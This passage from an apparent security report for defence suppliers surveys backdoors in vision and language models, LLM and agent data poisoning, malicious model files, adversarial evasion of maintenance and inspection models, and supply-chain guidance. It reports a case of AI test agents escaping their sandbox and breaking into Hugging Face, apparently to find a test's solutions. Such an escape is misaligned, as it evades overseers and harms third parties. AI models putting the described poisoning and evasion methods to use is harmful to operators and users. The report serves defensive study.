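- **|m|** is the sum of all the values in the mask, which measures how much of the photograph has changed.
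- **λ** is a positive number that sets how heavily the size of the change counts. If it is too low, the software may settle for a large patch that would fool any model. If it is too high, the software may shrink the mask until the trigger no longer works.

The software starts with a random mask and pattern, calculates which small adjustments would lower the total, makes them, and repeats this many times. Suppose the shop's model can give ten answers, "sound" and nine types of defect. The software runs ten searches, one for each answer. If forcing each defect requires changing at least 600 pixels, but forcing "sound" requires changing only 25, the shop has good reason to suspect a backdoor, and the recovered pattern should look something like a blue dot.

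The formula also shows which triggers the method can miss. It favours small masks, so it can overlook a colour filter that changes every pixel slightly. It also looks for one change that works on all the photographs, so it can miss a trigger that works only on cracked blades. The software could search for each pair of true and false answers separately, but with ten answers this would take 90 searches instead of ten, and the method already requires a lot of computation.

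Searching for triggers is even harder in text, because software can make a pixel slightly bluer and test whether this helps, but there is no halfway point between two words. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has a million billion possible triggers that are three fragments long. TrojAI's early language-model backdoors were easier to find than this suggests, because the models would complete a trigger when given its first word. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would produce the whole phrase after seeing "mercury". NIST's later backdoors, such as the advertisements, changed the meaning of the answer and did not rely on a fixed response.

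### What the programme found

In their summary, Reese and colleagues conclude that trigger inversion was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew. They also find that a detector built for images often fails on text, and that each new type of model required significant extra work from the teams. They do not give an overall detection rate, which would mean little because the rounds varied so much in difficulty.

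False alarms were a major problem throughout. A badly trained model that often mistakes one thing for another can look as if it contains a backdoor. A clean model can also look this way if it has a weak spot that an attacker could exploit by manipulating its inputs. The teams also found what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from innocent data, for example that an animal on grass is a cow. In the same way, an inspection model could learn that blades photographed on a certain tray are always sound. The shop would want to know about this accidental flaw, but it could not tell from the detector's warning whether the cause was sabotage or a poor set of photographs.

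False alarms would matter even more outside the competition, where backdoors are presumably rare. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct when half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI. When only one model in a thousand is poisoned, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, and a company screening its models will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

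Removing a backdoor from a model remains an unsolved problem. NIST scored attempts with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the trigger's effect that the repair eliminates by the share of the model's ordinary ability that survives. A repair that cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 20%, and accuracy from 95% to 90%, scores 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76. On a leaderboard from late 2024 for repairing language models, the best entry scored 0.52. An entry listed under the name of NIST's sample code came third with 0.45. Two other entries damaged the models so badly that the models answered only about a quarter of the questions correctly on a general knowledge exam, roughly what guessing would achieve on a test with four options per question. Even after a successful repair, a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean.

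The report is most pessimistic about large language models, which it calls a "security crisis". Attackers can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, and the report describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and too expensive to run for these models. It advises organisations to have a dedicated team or certification body test models before critical use, alongside careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring of the model's behaviour.

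### How little poison a language model needs

TrojAI mostly studied how to find backdoors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined how many poisoned training samples it takes to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training text. If so, large models would be fairly safe, since 0.1% of 260 billion tokens (word fragments) is 260 million, far more than most attackers could insert.

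The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each consisting of the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. These documents were intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

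At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, but 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200.

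The result removes one reason to think large models are safe, but it does not show that 250 web pages could sabotage a defence assistant. Gibberish does little damage because an engineer would notice it at once. Anthropic writes in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviour such as writing flawed code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier studies had found harder to implant.

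The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives the further training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. In a study described by Reese and colleagues, however, poisoning 0.1% of the original training text was enough for three out of four harmful behaviours to outlast later training. The exception was getting the model to ignore its safety rules.

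A second set of experiments by Souly and colleagues is closer to what a defence supplier might do. They fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. This behaviour is more harmful than gibberish, but the attacker has to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, and the researchers acknowledge that there is less research on how feasible this is. A depot that fine-tunes its mechanics' assistant on repair records from many subcontractors should not assume that many honest records will dilute a few malicious ones.

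### Backdoors in agents

A backdoor in an AI agent can trigger an action as well as a wrong answer. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors that made agents send confidential user information to an attacker's server. They tested agents that handle customer service tasks and agents that browse websites, built on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The attacker could get in at three points:

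- **The examples.** The attacker supplies recordings of an agent at work, a few of which show it leaking data when a trigger appears.
- **The base model.** The attacker publishes a model that already contains the backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- **The surroundings.** Many developers let a strong model carry out tasks and train a cheaper one on the recordings. The attacker hides an instruction and a trigger in a web page that the strong model visits. It obeys, the recording goes into the training data, and the cheaper model learns to leak data whenever it sees the trigger.

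All three routes worked. A small number of poisoned examples made agents leak data in over 80% of cases, while the agents remained good at their normal tasks. Four filters meant to block harmful behaviour and one detector based on weight analysis failed to stop the attack. The researchers ran each experiment only two or three times, on models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact rate may not carry over.

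The attack through the agent's surroundings is a form of prompt injection with a lasting effect. In the EchoLeak case, Microsoft could repair the product on its own servers, but once an injected instruction has shaped a model's weights, removing the web page that contained it no longer helps. Limits on outgoing traffic can still stop the agent from leaking data, but Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could train it to delete data or change permissions instead.

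### A backdoor outside the weights

A model normally comes with other files, including a wrapper, the code that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and a settings file, or metadata, which the wrapper reads. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) built a backdoor from these two files alone. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put two coded check values in the settings file. The wrapper changes the model's output only if the marker, combined with a secret key, matches one check value and the wrapper's own text matches the other. Inspecting either file alone reveals much less than a readable trigger would. They tested the method on 15 language and image-reading models.

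In the blade example, the model could correctly report a crack and the wrapper could then change the answer to "sound". Both TrojAI methods would find nothing if they examined only the model, because its weights are unchanged. Testing the whole inspection system on blades with known cracks would reveal this only if the hidden condition was active during the test.

The attack has practical limits. Someone has to supply the secret key on the computer where the system runs, which suggests an insider or an attacker who already has some access. The wrapper can change only what happens after the model produces its answer. The experiments also involve a single malicious developer who prepares both files, so they do not show that an attacker could divide a backdoor among several suppliers, each delivering a harmless-looking part. But they do imply that a company that builds one system from many suppliers'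 files needs to check the files together. Arif and colleagues propose software that verifies the wrapper each time the system runs. This would catch a change made after approval, but not a wrapper that was already malicious when the company approved it.

### Whether attackers or defenders have the harder job

An attacker who wants cracked blades to pass must get poisoned photographs into the right dataset, often without knowing when or how the shop will train its model. The backdoor then has to survive any later training, and somebody has to put the dot on real blades where the camera will see it. The attacker usually cannot test the finished model and may not find out for months whether the attack has worked. Anthropic argues that access to the training data has always been the main obstacle, more than the number of documents. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender,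 who can examine the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan.

Defenders have this advantage only if they have the training data. An organisation that trained its own model can search that data for suspicious photographs. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the examples with the lowest error after training are a good place to start looking. Some clean examples are just as easy to learn, so a simple cut-off will not separate the two perfectly.

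Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and two universities, test a related approach in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, using a model that detects network intrusions. They look for groups of inputs that lead the model to rely on the same few features in an unusual way, then cut the connections responsible. They report that this removed the backdoor without harming normal performance. However, the model had only about 10,500 weights, and the method requires data in which the trigger appears often enough. In their experiments, it appeared in 1% of the samples. They argue that armed forces must expect advanced adversaries but often have to rely on public datasets because good labelled data is scarce.

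A shop that bought its model has neither the training data nor, in most cases, the staff to run TrojAI's methods, but it can still X-ray a random sample of the blades that the model passes. If a saboteur has marked 20 cracked blades and the model passes them all, X-raying a tenth of the passed blades has about an 88% chance of catching at least one. The shop does not need to know the trigger, but the checks take time and inspectors, which it may have bought the model to save.

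None of these studies reports a confirmed backdoor attack on a defence supplier's model. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen "in the wild", and they found no coordinated attack when they ran their detectors on models from public repositories. This is somewhat reassuring, but the detectors struggle with large models, and a dormant backdoor has no effects for a victim to notice and report. The closest real incidents they describe are cruder. Spammers have tried to mislead Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it classifies as spam, and an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, allegedly sabotaged a model's training by tampering with code.

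## Models and software taken from outside: the Hugging Face intrusion and the joint guidance

A defence supplier that builds its own AI tool still uses mostly parts made by others. If the machine shop hired a programmer to set up its blade inspection, the programmer would almost certainly start from an image model that a university or technology company had already trained. Training one from scratch takes far more photographs and computing power than a small firm has. The programmer would probably get the model from a model hub, a public site where developers download models and datasets. In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the most widely used hubs.

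### What an AI system is made of

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, lists six things that the makers of an AI system often have to obtain or manage: training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. For the shop, they might look like this.

| Component | In the blade inspection system | What a compromise could do |
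|---|---|---|
| Training data | The shop's blade photographs, and the public images behind the original model | Teach the model to pass certain cracked blades |
| Model | An image model from a hub | Bring in a backdoor, or run hidden code when the shop opens the file |
| Software | Libraries that prepare the photographs and run the model | Steal files and passwords, or change the model's answers |
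| Infrastructure | The shop's server and network, or rented cloud machines | Expose everything stored there, or stop inspections |
| Hardware | Graphics processors, with their drivers and firmware | Give an intruder a foothold that ordinary security software may not check |
| Third-party services | Photograph labelling, cloud hosting, remote support | Expose the shop's data through another company's mistake |

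The shop deals directly with only a few of the companies behind these parts. The library that runs the model depends on other libraries, and the original model may have been trained on images that nobody can now trace. Many suppliers may also depend on the same part, so an intrusion at a hub matters to companies that were not its target. An attacker who altered a popular model there could reach dozens of otherwise unconnected firms.

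### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which model the system used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had been testing how well they could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Both companies believe that the agents were looking for the solutions to the test.

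The agents escaped from the test environment through a flaw in the server that supplied it with software packages. They then ran their own code on Hugging Face's systems, using login credentials they had found online and flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the intruders ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained internal credentials, gained the equivalent of administrator access to a connected cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

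Hugging Face uses language models to sort security alerts, and this system helped it find the intrusion by connecting several signals that together pointed to a compromise. Staff then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. As a precaution, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens, the codes that let software log in to their accounts.

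OpenAI took longer to notice the intrusion. One of its monitoring tools had flagged suspicious agent activity in the research environment on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

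Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial language models, but these refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines. Hugging Face advises other organisations to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. The advice suits defence suppliers, whose attack records may contain controlled information that they cannot send to an ordinary outside service. But GLM-5.2 comes from a Chinese company, Z.ai, so a US contractor would probably want a different model.

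### Whether anyone altered a hosted model

Hugging Face says it found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and that its checks found its published software packages clean. The agents uploaded their own datasets to get in and to carry information out. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only existing customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. They also read some records of search queries. These findings supersede early press accounts such as MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*, which reported that Hugging Face had stopped the agents before they compromised any customer data.

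No defence supplier is known to have been harmed. A supplier would presumably have lost data only if it owned one of the five datasets or an account that the agents used elsewhere. OpenAI says the agents used four accounts on four other services during the attack, but does not name the owners.

"No evidence of tampering" describes what investigators saw in the records they had. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, that the absence of an unauthorised package does not mean the agents lacked the access to publish one. This seems right, since OpenAI reports that one agent found 14 users' credentials and confirmed that their accounts had read and write access to the platform. An attacker who wanted to sabotage models rather than pass a test might have started with whatever those users had published.

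A supplier that downloaded a model that week and cannot check the file itself therefore has to rely on Hugging Face's investigation, which seems to have been thorough.

### What federal officials drew from it

Pete Waterman, the director of the cloud-vetting programme FedRAMP, gave the clearest reaction from a serving official. He said on 23 July that some companies had told FedRAMP they lacked the resources to fix known flaws in internet-facing systems as quickly as it expects. "I don't want you in the FedRAMP marketplace", he replied, according to MeriTalk. If FedRAMP requires faster fixes in its Moderate baseline, some of the cloud providers that defence suppliers use may struggle to comply.

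In October, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) led a group of federal agencies that published guidance for developers of the most advanced models. The agencies urge these developers to strengthen their sandboxes, the closed environments in which they test models, so that models cannot escape. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as the government's most detailed on the subject. However, it is voluntary and aimed at companies like OpenAI, and a supplier such as a machine shop can do little about those companies' sandboxes.

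Former officials and company executives spoke more directly about contractors in Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). Leslie Nielsen, security chief of the email security firm Mimecast, said contractors may separate their federal systems from their commercial ones, but the same employees often use both, so a break-in on one side could lead to the other. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, thought a federal incident could begin with an authorised security test that went wrong. Another executive put the odds of a comparable federal incident at "seven out of 10", though nobody has a sound basis for such a number. Most of those interviewed work for companies that sell security products.

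Several of them also said that the agents had used familiar techniques, such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems, but faster and more persistently than people do. If so, a supplier's ordinary defences still help, as long as they work without waiting for a person to react.

### How a model file can run code

The agents at Hugging Face got their code to run by uploading datasets. A similar danger exists for anyone who downloads a model.

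To share a trained model, a developer has to save its weights in a file, which is called serialisation. For years developers usually used pickle, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and the computer carries them out when it opens the file. A typical instruction creates a table and fills it with the numbers that follow, but an instruction can also call almost any function on the computer, including one that starts another program.

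An attacker could download a good image model, add one instruction to the top of the file and upload it again under a similar name. When the machine shop's programmer opens the file, the extra instruction runs with the programmer's permissions and could copy the blade drawings to an outside server. The rest of the file then loads normally, and the model inspects blades as well as before. The damage happens before the model processes any photographs, so testing its accuracy would not help.

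The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research showing that attackers were still uploading malicious model files to popular sharing sites without triggering the sites' security checks. According to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*, a repository falsely using OpenAI's name became popular on Hugging Face before anyone noticed its malware.

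Safer formats contain no instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores an index of the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The software that opens the file only copies numbers into memory. The Australian agency says that such formats rarely have significant drawbacks and recommends using them wherever possible. It also recommends "weight-only" settings, which are meant to block instructions in older files. These settings are less dependable. In April 2025, the developers of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, disclosed that attackers could bypass this setting in versions up to 2.5.1.

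A safer format does not remove a backdoor. In the earlier example, the model had learned to subtract 9 points when a photograph contained a blue dot. That −9 is stored among the weights, and safetensors preserves it exactly. The format also covers only the weights, so a script supplied with the model to prepare the photographs could still contain malicious code. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan. A safer format keeps these pieces from running on their own, but another program on the same computer could still reassemble them.

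### The joint guidance

The Australian agency first published its guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), on 16 October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The current version lists seven partners: the US National Security Agency, the UK National Cyber Security Centre, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore and South Korea. The guidance is general, non-binding advice for governments and large organisations, and is not specific to defence. For each risk, it gives a question that a buyer can ask a vendor, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" A prime contractor could send these questions to its suppliers, but a supplier with 30 employees would find many of them hard to answer.

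#### Training data

The agencies warn that training data may be poor or biased even without tampering, that an attacker may poison it, and that someone may extract it from the finished model. Extraction is possible because models can retain traces of their training examples. An attacker may be able to tell whether a particular photograph was in the training set, or recover some of the content. A defence supplier may therefore need to protect a model trained on controlled drawings as carefully as the drawings themselves.

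The agencies say prevention often works better than detection here. They advise organisations to document how they collect data, prefer reputable sources, and keep outside data on an isolated machine until they have tested it. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this last precaution, since the harmful files were datasets. To limit extraction, a supplier can remove details the model does not need, such as serial numbers, or replace sensitive examples with artificial ones.

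A more elaborate measure is to train several models on different data and compare their answers. The shop could buy photographs from three contractors and train one model on each set. If an attacker at one contractor has taught a model to pass blades with blue dots, the other two will still flag the crack, and the disagreement will expose the problem. The shop has to keep the three sets apart, because if it mixes them and divides them at random, each model gets about 67 of the attacker's 200 photographs and may learn the same backdoor. The method also roughly triples the cost of training, and the agencies accept that it may not be practical for less risky uses.

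How often attackers poison data is uncertain. The first version of the guidance cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The update says only "several organisations" and does not explain the change. Both versions say that adversaries are already poisoning training data, whereas Reese and colleagues wrote in the TrojAI report that hidden triggers were not being seen in practice. Both statements could be true if most poisoning is crude and aims only to make a model worse, but 25% looks high.

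#### Models

Besides files that run code, the agencies warn about backdoors, hidden malware and inputs designed to fool a finished model. They mainly advise checking a model on arrival, keeping a register of approved versions and monitoring the model's answers during use. They also suggest further training and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. Both can disrupt hidden malware and some forms of poisoning, but they often reduce accuracy.

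The agencies are more optimistic here than TrojAI's results justify. They recommend performance tests to reveal poisoning, but a backdoored model usually does well in such tests. They describe pruning and further training as effective, although the TrojAI teams never found a reliable way to remove a backdoor. They do say that the techniques reduce only "some" attacks, and that it can be hard to verify how well the growing range of security tools works. Suppliers should treat the listed measures as ways to make attacks harder, not as a procedure for certifying a model.

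One proposal, the reproducible build, would give much stronger evidence if it were practical. The developer publishes the parts of a model with instructions for assembling them, and the buyer follows the instructions and checks that the result is identical. For a large model, this would mean repeating a training run that may have cost millions of dollars, and tiny differences in how the processors round numbers can still produce different weights. The method is more realistic for a small model that a supplier has adapted to one task.

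#### Software, infrastructure and hardware

The advice on software is the most conventional part of the guidance: checking that packages are genuine, scanning them, installing security updates and giving each program only the permissions it needs. It probably also matters most day to day, because attacks through software packages have already happened. The agencies mention a published AI library that an attacker compromised in 2024, so that people who installed it also installed a cryptocurrency miner. The description fits Ultralytics, a library for detecting objects in images, which a programmer might plausibly install when building an inspection system. The attacker could have used the same access to steal drawings.

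Most hardware risks in AI systems are the same as in any other computer. AI processors add their own drivers and firmware, and an attacker who controls these may be difficult to detect. The agencies advise organisations to accept only signed drivers and firmware, to use computers that check their own software when they start, and to manage those computers over a separate network.

#### Third-party services

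An outside provider can pass on a compromise of its own systems or of another customer's account. It may also be unclear who is responsible for what, so each side may assume that the other is monitoring security. The agencies recommend a contract that assigns these responsibilities, limits the use of the customer's data for training, gives the customer the right to audit the provider, and sets terms for keeping the service running. A prime contractor can negotiate such terms, but a machine shop that buys a standard subscription will normally have to accept the provider's. The prime may therefore need to negotiate on its suppliers' behalf or choose the service for them.

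### Following one model from hub to contractor

Three kinds of record can help a buyer find out what it has received. A cryptographic signature shows who approved a file and whether it has changed since. A provenance record describes how a model was made and from what. An AI bill of materials, or AI BOM, is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in an AI system, with their origins.

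Suppose a university group publishes an image model, a software company adapts it to turbine blades, and the machine shop buys the result.

1. **Publication.** The university runs the model file through a formula that produces a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint. With the common SHA-256 formula, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The university then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it keeps away from the hub. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key.
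2. **Download.** The software company calculates the hash again and checks the signature. An intruder at the hub could replace the model and also the hash printed beside it. Without the private key, the intruder could not produce a valid signature for the new file.
3. **Adaptation.** The company trains the model further on 10,000 blade photographs. This changes the weights, so the university's signature no longer fits. The company signs the new file with its own key and writes a provenance record, which gives the hashes of the original model, the photographs and the training program.
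4. **Delivery.** The shop receives the model with an AI BOM that lists the original model, the photographs, the software libraries and the wrapper code, together with their versions and known limitations. It checks the company's signature and adds the hash to its register of approved models.
5. **Use.** The inspection station recalculates the hash each time it loads the model and refuses to start if the hash does not match the register. This would stop someone from quietly swapping the model after its approval.

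Each record answers a fairly narrow question.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which somebody calculated the hash | Who made the file |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key approved this exact file | Whether a thief used the key, and whether the signer tested the model |
| Provenance record | How the maker says it produced the model | Whether the account is true and complete |
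| AI BOM | Which parts the maker says the system contains | Whether a part is missing from the list, and whether the listed parts are sound |

A valid signature also means little unless the buyer knows whose key it is. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could not have signed their files with OpenAI's key, but they could have signed with their own, and the check would have succeeded.

The attacker with the blue dots could instead work for the firm that photographed the blades. The software company would then receive 200 poisoned photographs, calculate their hashes, train the model and sign it. Every check would succeed, because nobody changed the photographs or the model after the company recorded them. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise says that checking a data file against its source does not reveal changes made before the file was published. The records would show that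 the shop has exactly the model the company meant to send, but the model would still pass cracked blades.

The records become more useful once somebody discovers the problem. If the police arrest the photographer a year later, every firm with a good AI BOM can search it for that set of photographs and find the affected models the same day. Without one, the prime contractor would have to ask hundreds of suppliers, many of whom would not know. The provenance record also identifies the university's original model, which an investigator can use as a reference copy to make weight analysis easier.

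Signing the whole delivery is important because a signature on the weights alone would not cover the wrapper and settings file, where Arif and colleagues hid their backdoor.

### Standards and adoption in 2026

Most of the technical formats exist. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, added fields for models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first full version of its tool for signing models in April 2025. But provenance records that show every change to a dataset since its creation are still in development, according to the Australian agency.

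Official advice became firmer between the two versions of the guidance. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate described AI BOMs as "emerging" and expected them to help in future. The March 2026 version tells organisations to "require and maintain" an AI BOM and a list of ordinary software components, or equivalent documents. Further down, it still calls AI BOMs emerging, which is probably accurate. The Pentagon's August instruction on software also requires record-keeping, but that rule covers the department's own teams. The rules that follow from Section 1513 of the 2026 defence act will largely determine what contractors have to disclose.

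It is harder to tell how many suppliers keep such records or check the ones they receive, and the guidance gives no figures. One obstacle is that many developers of popular open-weight models do not publish their training data. A contractor that adapts one of these models can record its name, version and hash, but not the origin of its training data. The contractor could insist on a model with full documentation, as the agencies recommend, but would then have far fewer models to choose from.

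## False readings and altered images: attacks on maintenance and inspection models

A signed model with a complete bill of materials can still give a wrong answer if an attacker alters its input, such as a temperature reading from an engine or a photograph of a blade. This kind of attack, called evasion, requires no access to the training data or the model hub and can start long after the buyer has approved the model.

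### How the two kinds of model work

A maintenance model estimates an engine's remaining useful life, or how long it can run before it needs repair or replacement. Developers train it on sensor records from engines that ran until they failed. If an engine failed after 192 cycles (a cycle is one period of operation, such as a flight), it had 92 cycles left at cycle 100, so the developers label that point "92". The model learns to predict each label from the preceding readings, such as the last 30 cycles of temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds. In use, it receives new readings in batches and raises an alert when the predicted life falls below a threshold.

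*Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) explains that such estimates let operators service equipment according to its condition instead of at fixed intervals, and plan their stock of spare parts. A false estimate could therefore also distort orders to the machine shop.

Inspection models come in two main types. Classifiers, like the blade model in earlier sections, learn from labelled examples of sound and defective parts. Anomaly detectors learn mostly from sound parts and flag whatever looks unusual. Anomaly detectors are attractive because factories have few defective parts to train them on. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) cites this shortage as one reason why good test results often fail to carry over to real production lines.

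*Interpretable Computer Vision for Defect Detection in X-ray Tomography* (2026) describes networks that look for internal defects in three-dimensional X-ray scans of ceramic composites for aircraft engines. They judge small patches of the scan one at a time and combine the results into a map of the part. The usual networks output a probability of "defect" with little indication of why, so an inspector cannot easily tell whether to trust a low probability.

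### What a wrong answer costs

If a maintenance model overestimates an engine's life, the depot may leave the engine in service until it fails, possibly in flight. If the model underestimates the engine's life, the depot withdraws a sound engine, uses up spare parts and loses the use of an aircraft for a few days. Inspection models can make the same two kinds of error, by passing a cracked blade or rejecting good ones.

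Missing a failure is normally far more expensive than making an unnecessary repair. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026), a study of attacks on maintenance systems, assumes that a missed failure costs $50,000 and an unnecessary repair $200. A lost fighter would cost vastly more, but even at these prices it pays to service an engine as soon as its chance of failing exceeds 0.4%.

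However, cautious thresholds make false alarms easier to provoke. A few unnecessary repairs are mostly a nuisance in peacetime, but during a crisis an adversary might gain a lot by getting an air force to withdraw sound aircraft, and could do so without killing anyone.

### The basic method

The simplest way to calculate an evasion attack is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

- **x** is the original input, for example a list of sensor readings.
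- **x′** is the altered input that the attacker gives to the model.
- **L** is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one.
- **∇L** is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It contains one number per reading, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that reading goes up slightly.
- **sign** keeps only the direction: +1 if raising the reading increases the loss, −1 if lowering it does, and 0 if a small change makes no difference.
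- **ε** (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows in any one reading.

The attacker therefore moves every reading by the same small amount, each in the direction that makes the answer worse.

Suppose a simplified model predicts remaining life as a weighted sum of 20 readings, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀. To make an engine look healthier, the attacker raises each reading that has a positive weight and lowers each one that has a negative weight. Every reading then adds ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the prediction rises by

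ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₀|)

If every weight has an absolute value of 2 and ε is 1, the prediction rises by 1 × 20 × 2 = 40 cycles. An engine with 15 cycles left would then appear to have 55. If the attacker instead moved each reading up or down by 1 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the prediction would typically move by only about 9 cycles.

The formula pushes the prediction further in whichever direction it is already wrong. An attacker who wants to push it in a particular direction can replace the loss with the predicted life and raise or lower that instead.

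Images are vulnerable for the same reason, because they contain so many numbers. In the simplified inspection model from the section on backdoors, a cracked blade scored 4 points, and any blade scoring above zero failed. Suppose the score also depends on each of 10,000 pixels, by 0.001 points on average per level of brightness. Changing every pixel by one level out of 256, which nobody would notice, can lower the score by 10 points, so that the cracked blade scores −6 and passes.

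For small changes to its input, a real network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, with the gradient in place of the weights. Attackers can improve the result by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one, while keeping the total change to each reading within ε. This is called the basic iterative method.

### The turbofan experiments of 2019 and 2020

The early experiments on engines used C-MAPSS, a NASA dataset of simulated turbofan engines wearing out, with 21 sensors per engine. Mode, Calyam and Hoque (2019), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things*, trained three common types of neural network on it: a convolutional neural network (CNN) and two types designed for sequences, LSTM and GRU. They then falsified two temperatures and a pressure on 37 engines from cycle 130 onwards. They added either a constant 0.02% or a random 0.01% to 0.05% to the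 readings, without calculating gradients.

Mode and colleagues measured the damage by root mean square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors. The random changes raised the CNN's error from 7.5 to 139 cycles and the GRU's from 5.4 to 44. When the false data lasted only 20 cycles, the errors were 47 and 19. In one engine they examined closely, the predictions took more than 45 cycles to recover from the 20-cycle attack. Under the longer attack, the LSTM and GRU predicted about 200 cycles of life for this engine while its true remaining life was falling below 100.

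A year later, Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, applied the gradient methods to the same dataset. They set ε to 0.3 on sensor readings normalised to a common scale. The table gives the errors in cycles, calculated from the percentage increases they report.

| Model | No attack | One step | 100 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
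| CNN | 7.9 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 |
| GRU | 5.8 | 17.0 | 31.5 |

The attacks also worked on models they were not designed for. Readings altered in small steps to fool the CNN raised the GRU's error from 5.8 to 24.1 cycles. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a substitute model without seeing the real one.

The 2019 changes were a small percentage of the whole reading but can be large relative to the signal of wear. If a temperature rises from 640 to 644 degrees over an engine's life, a 0.05% change is 0.32 degrees, or 8% of the total rise. Even so, it is odd that random changes to three sensors did more damage to the CNN than calculated changes to all the useful ones. The 2019 errors may reflect something peculiar to those networks, and the 2020 figures seem a safer guide.

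### A more demanding test in 2026

In November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues returned to the NASA data and traced the attack's effects beyond the prediction to the decision to service an engine. They trained an LSTM on windows of 30 cycles and tested it on all 10,196 windows from 100 engines. They counted an engine as critical when it had fewer than 25 cycles left and healthy when it had more than 60.

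The main attack used a universal perturbation, a single pattern of false readings that the attacker calculates once and adds to any engine's data. It shifted predictions by 65 cycles on average, almost always towards failure. When the system had no defence, the attack led it to order immediate maintenance in 70% of the windows from healthy engines.

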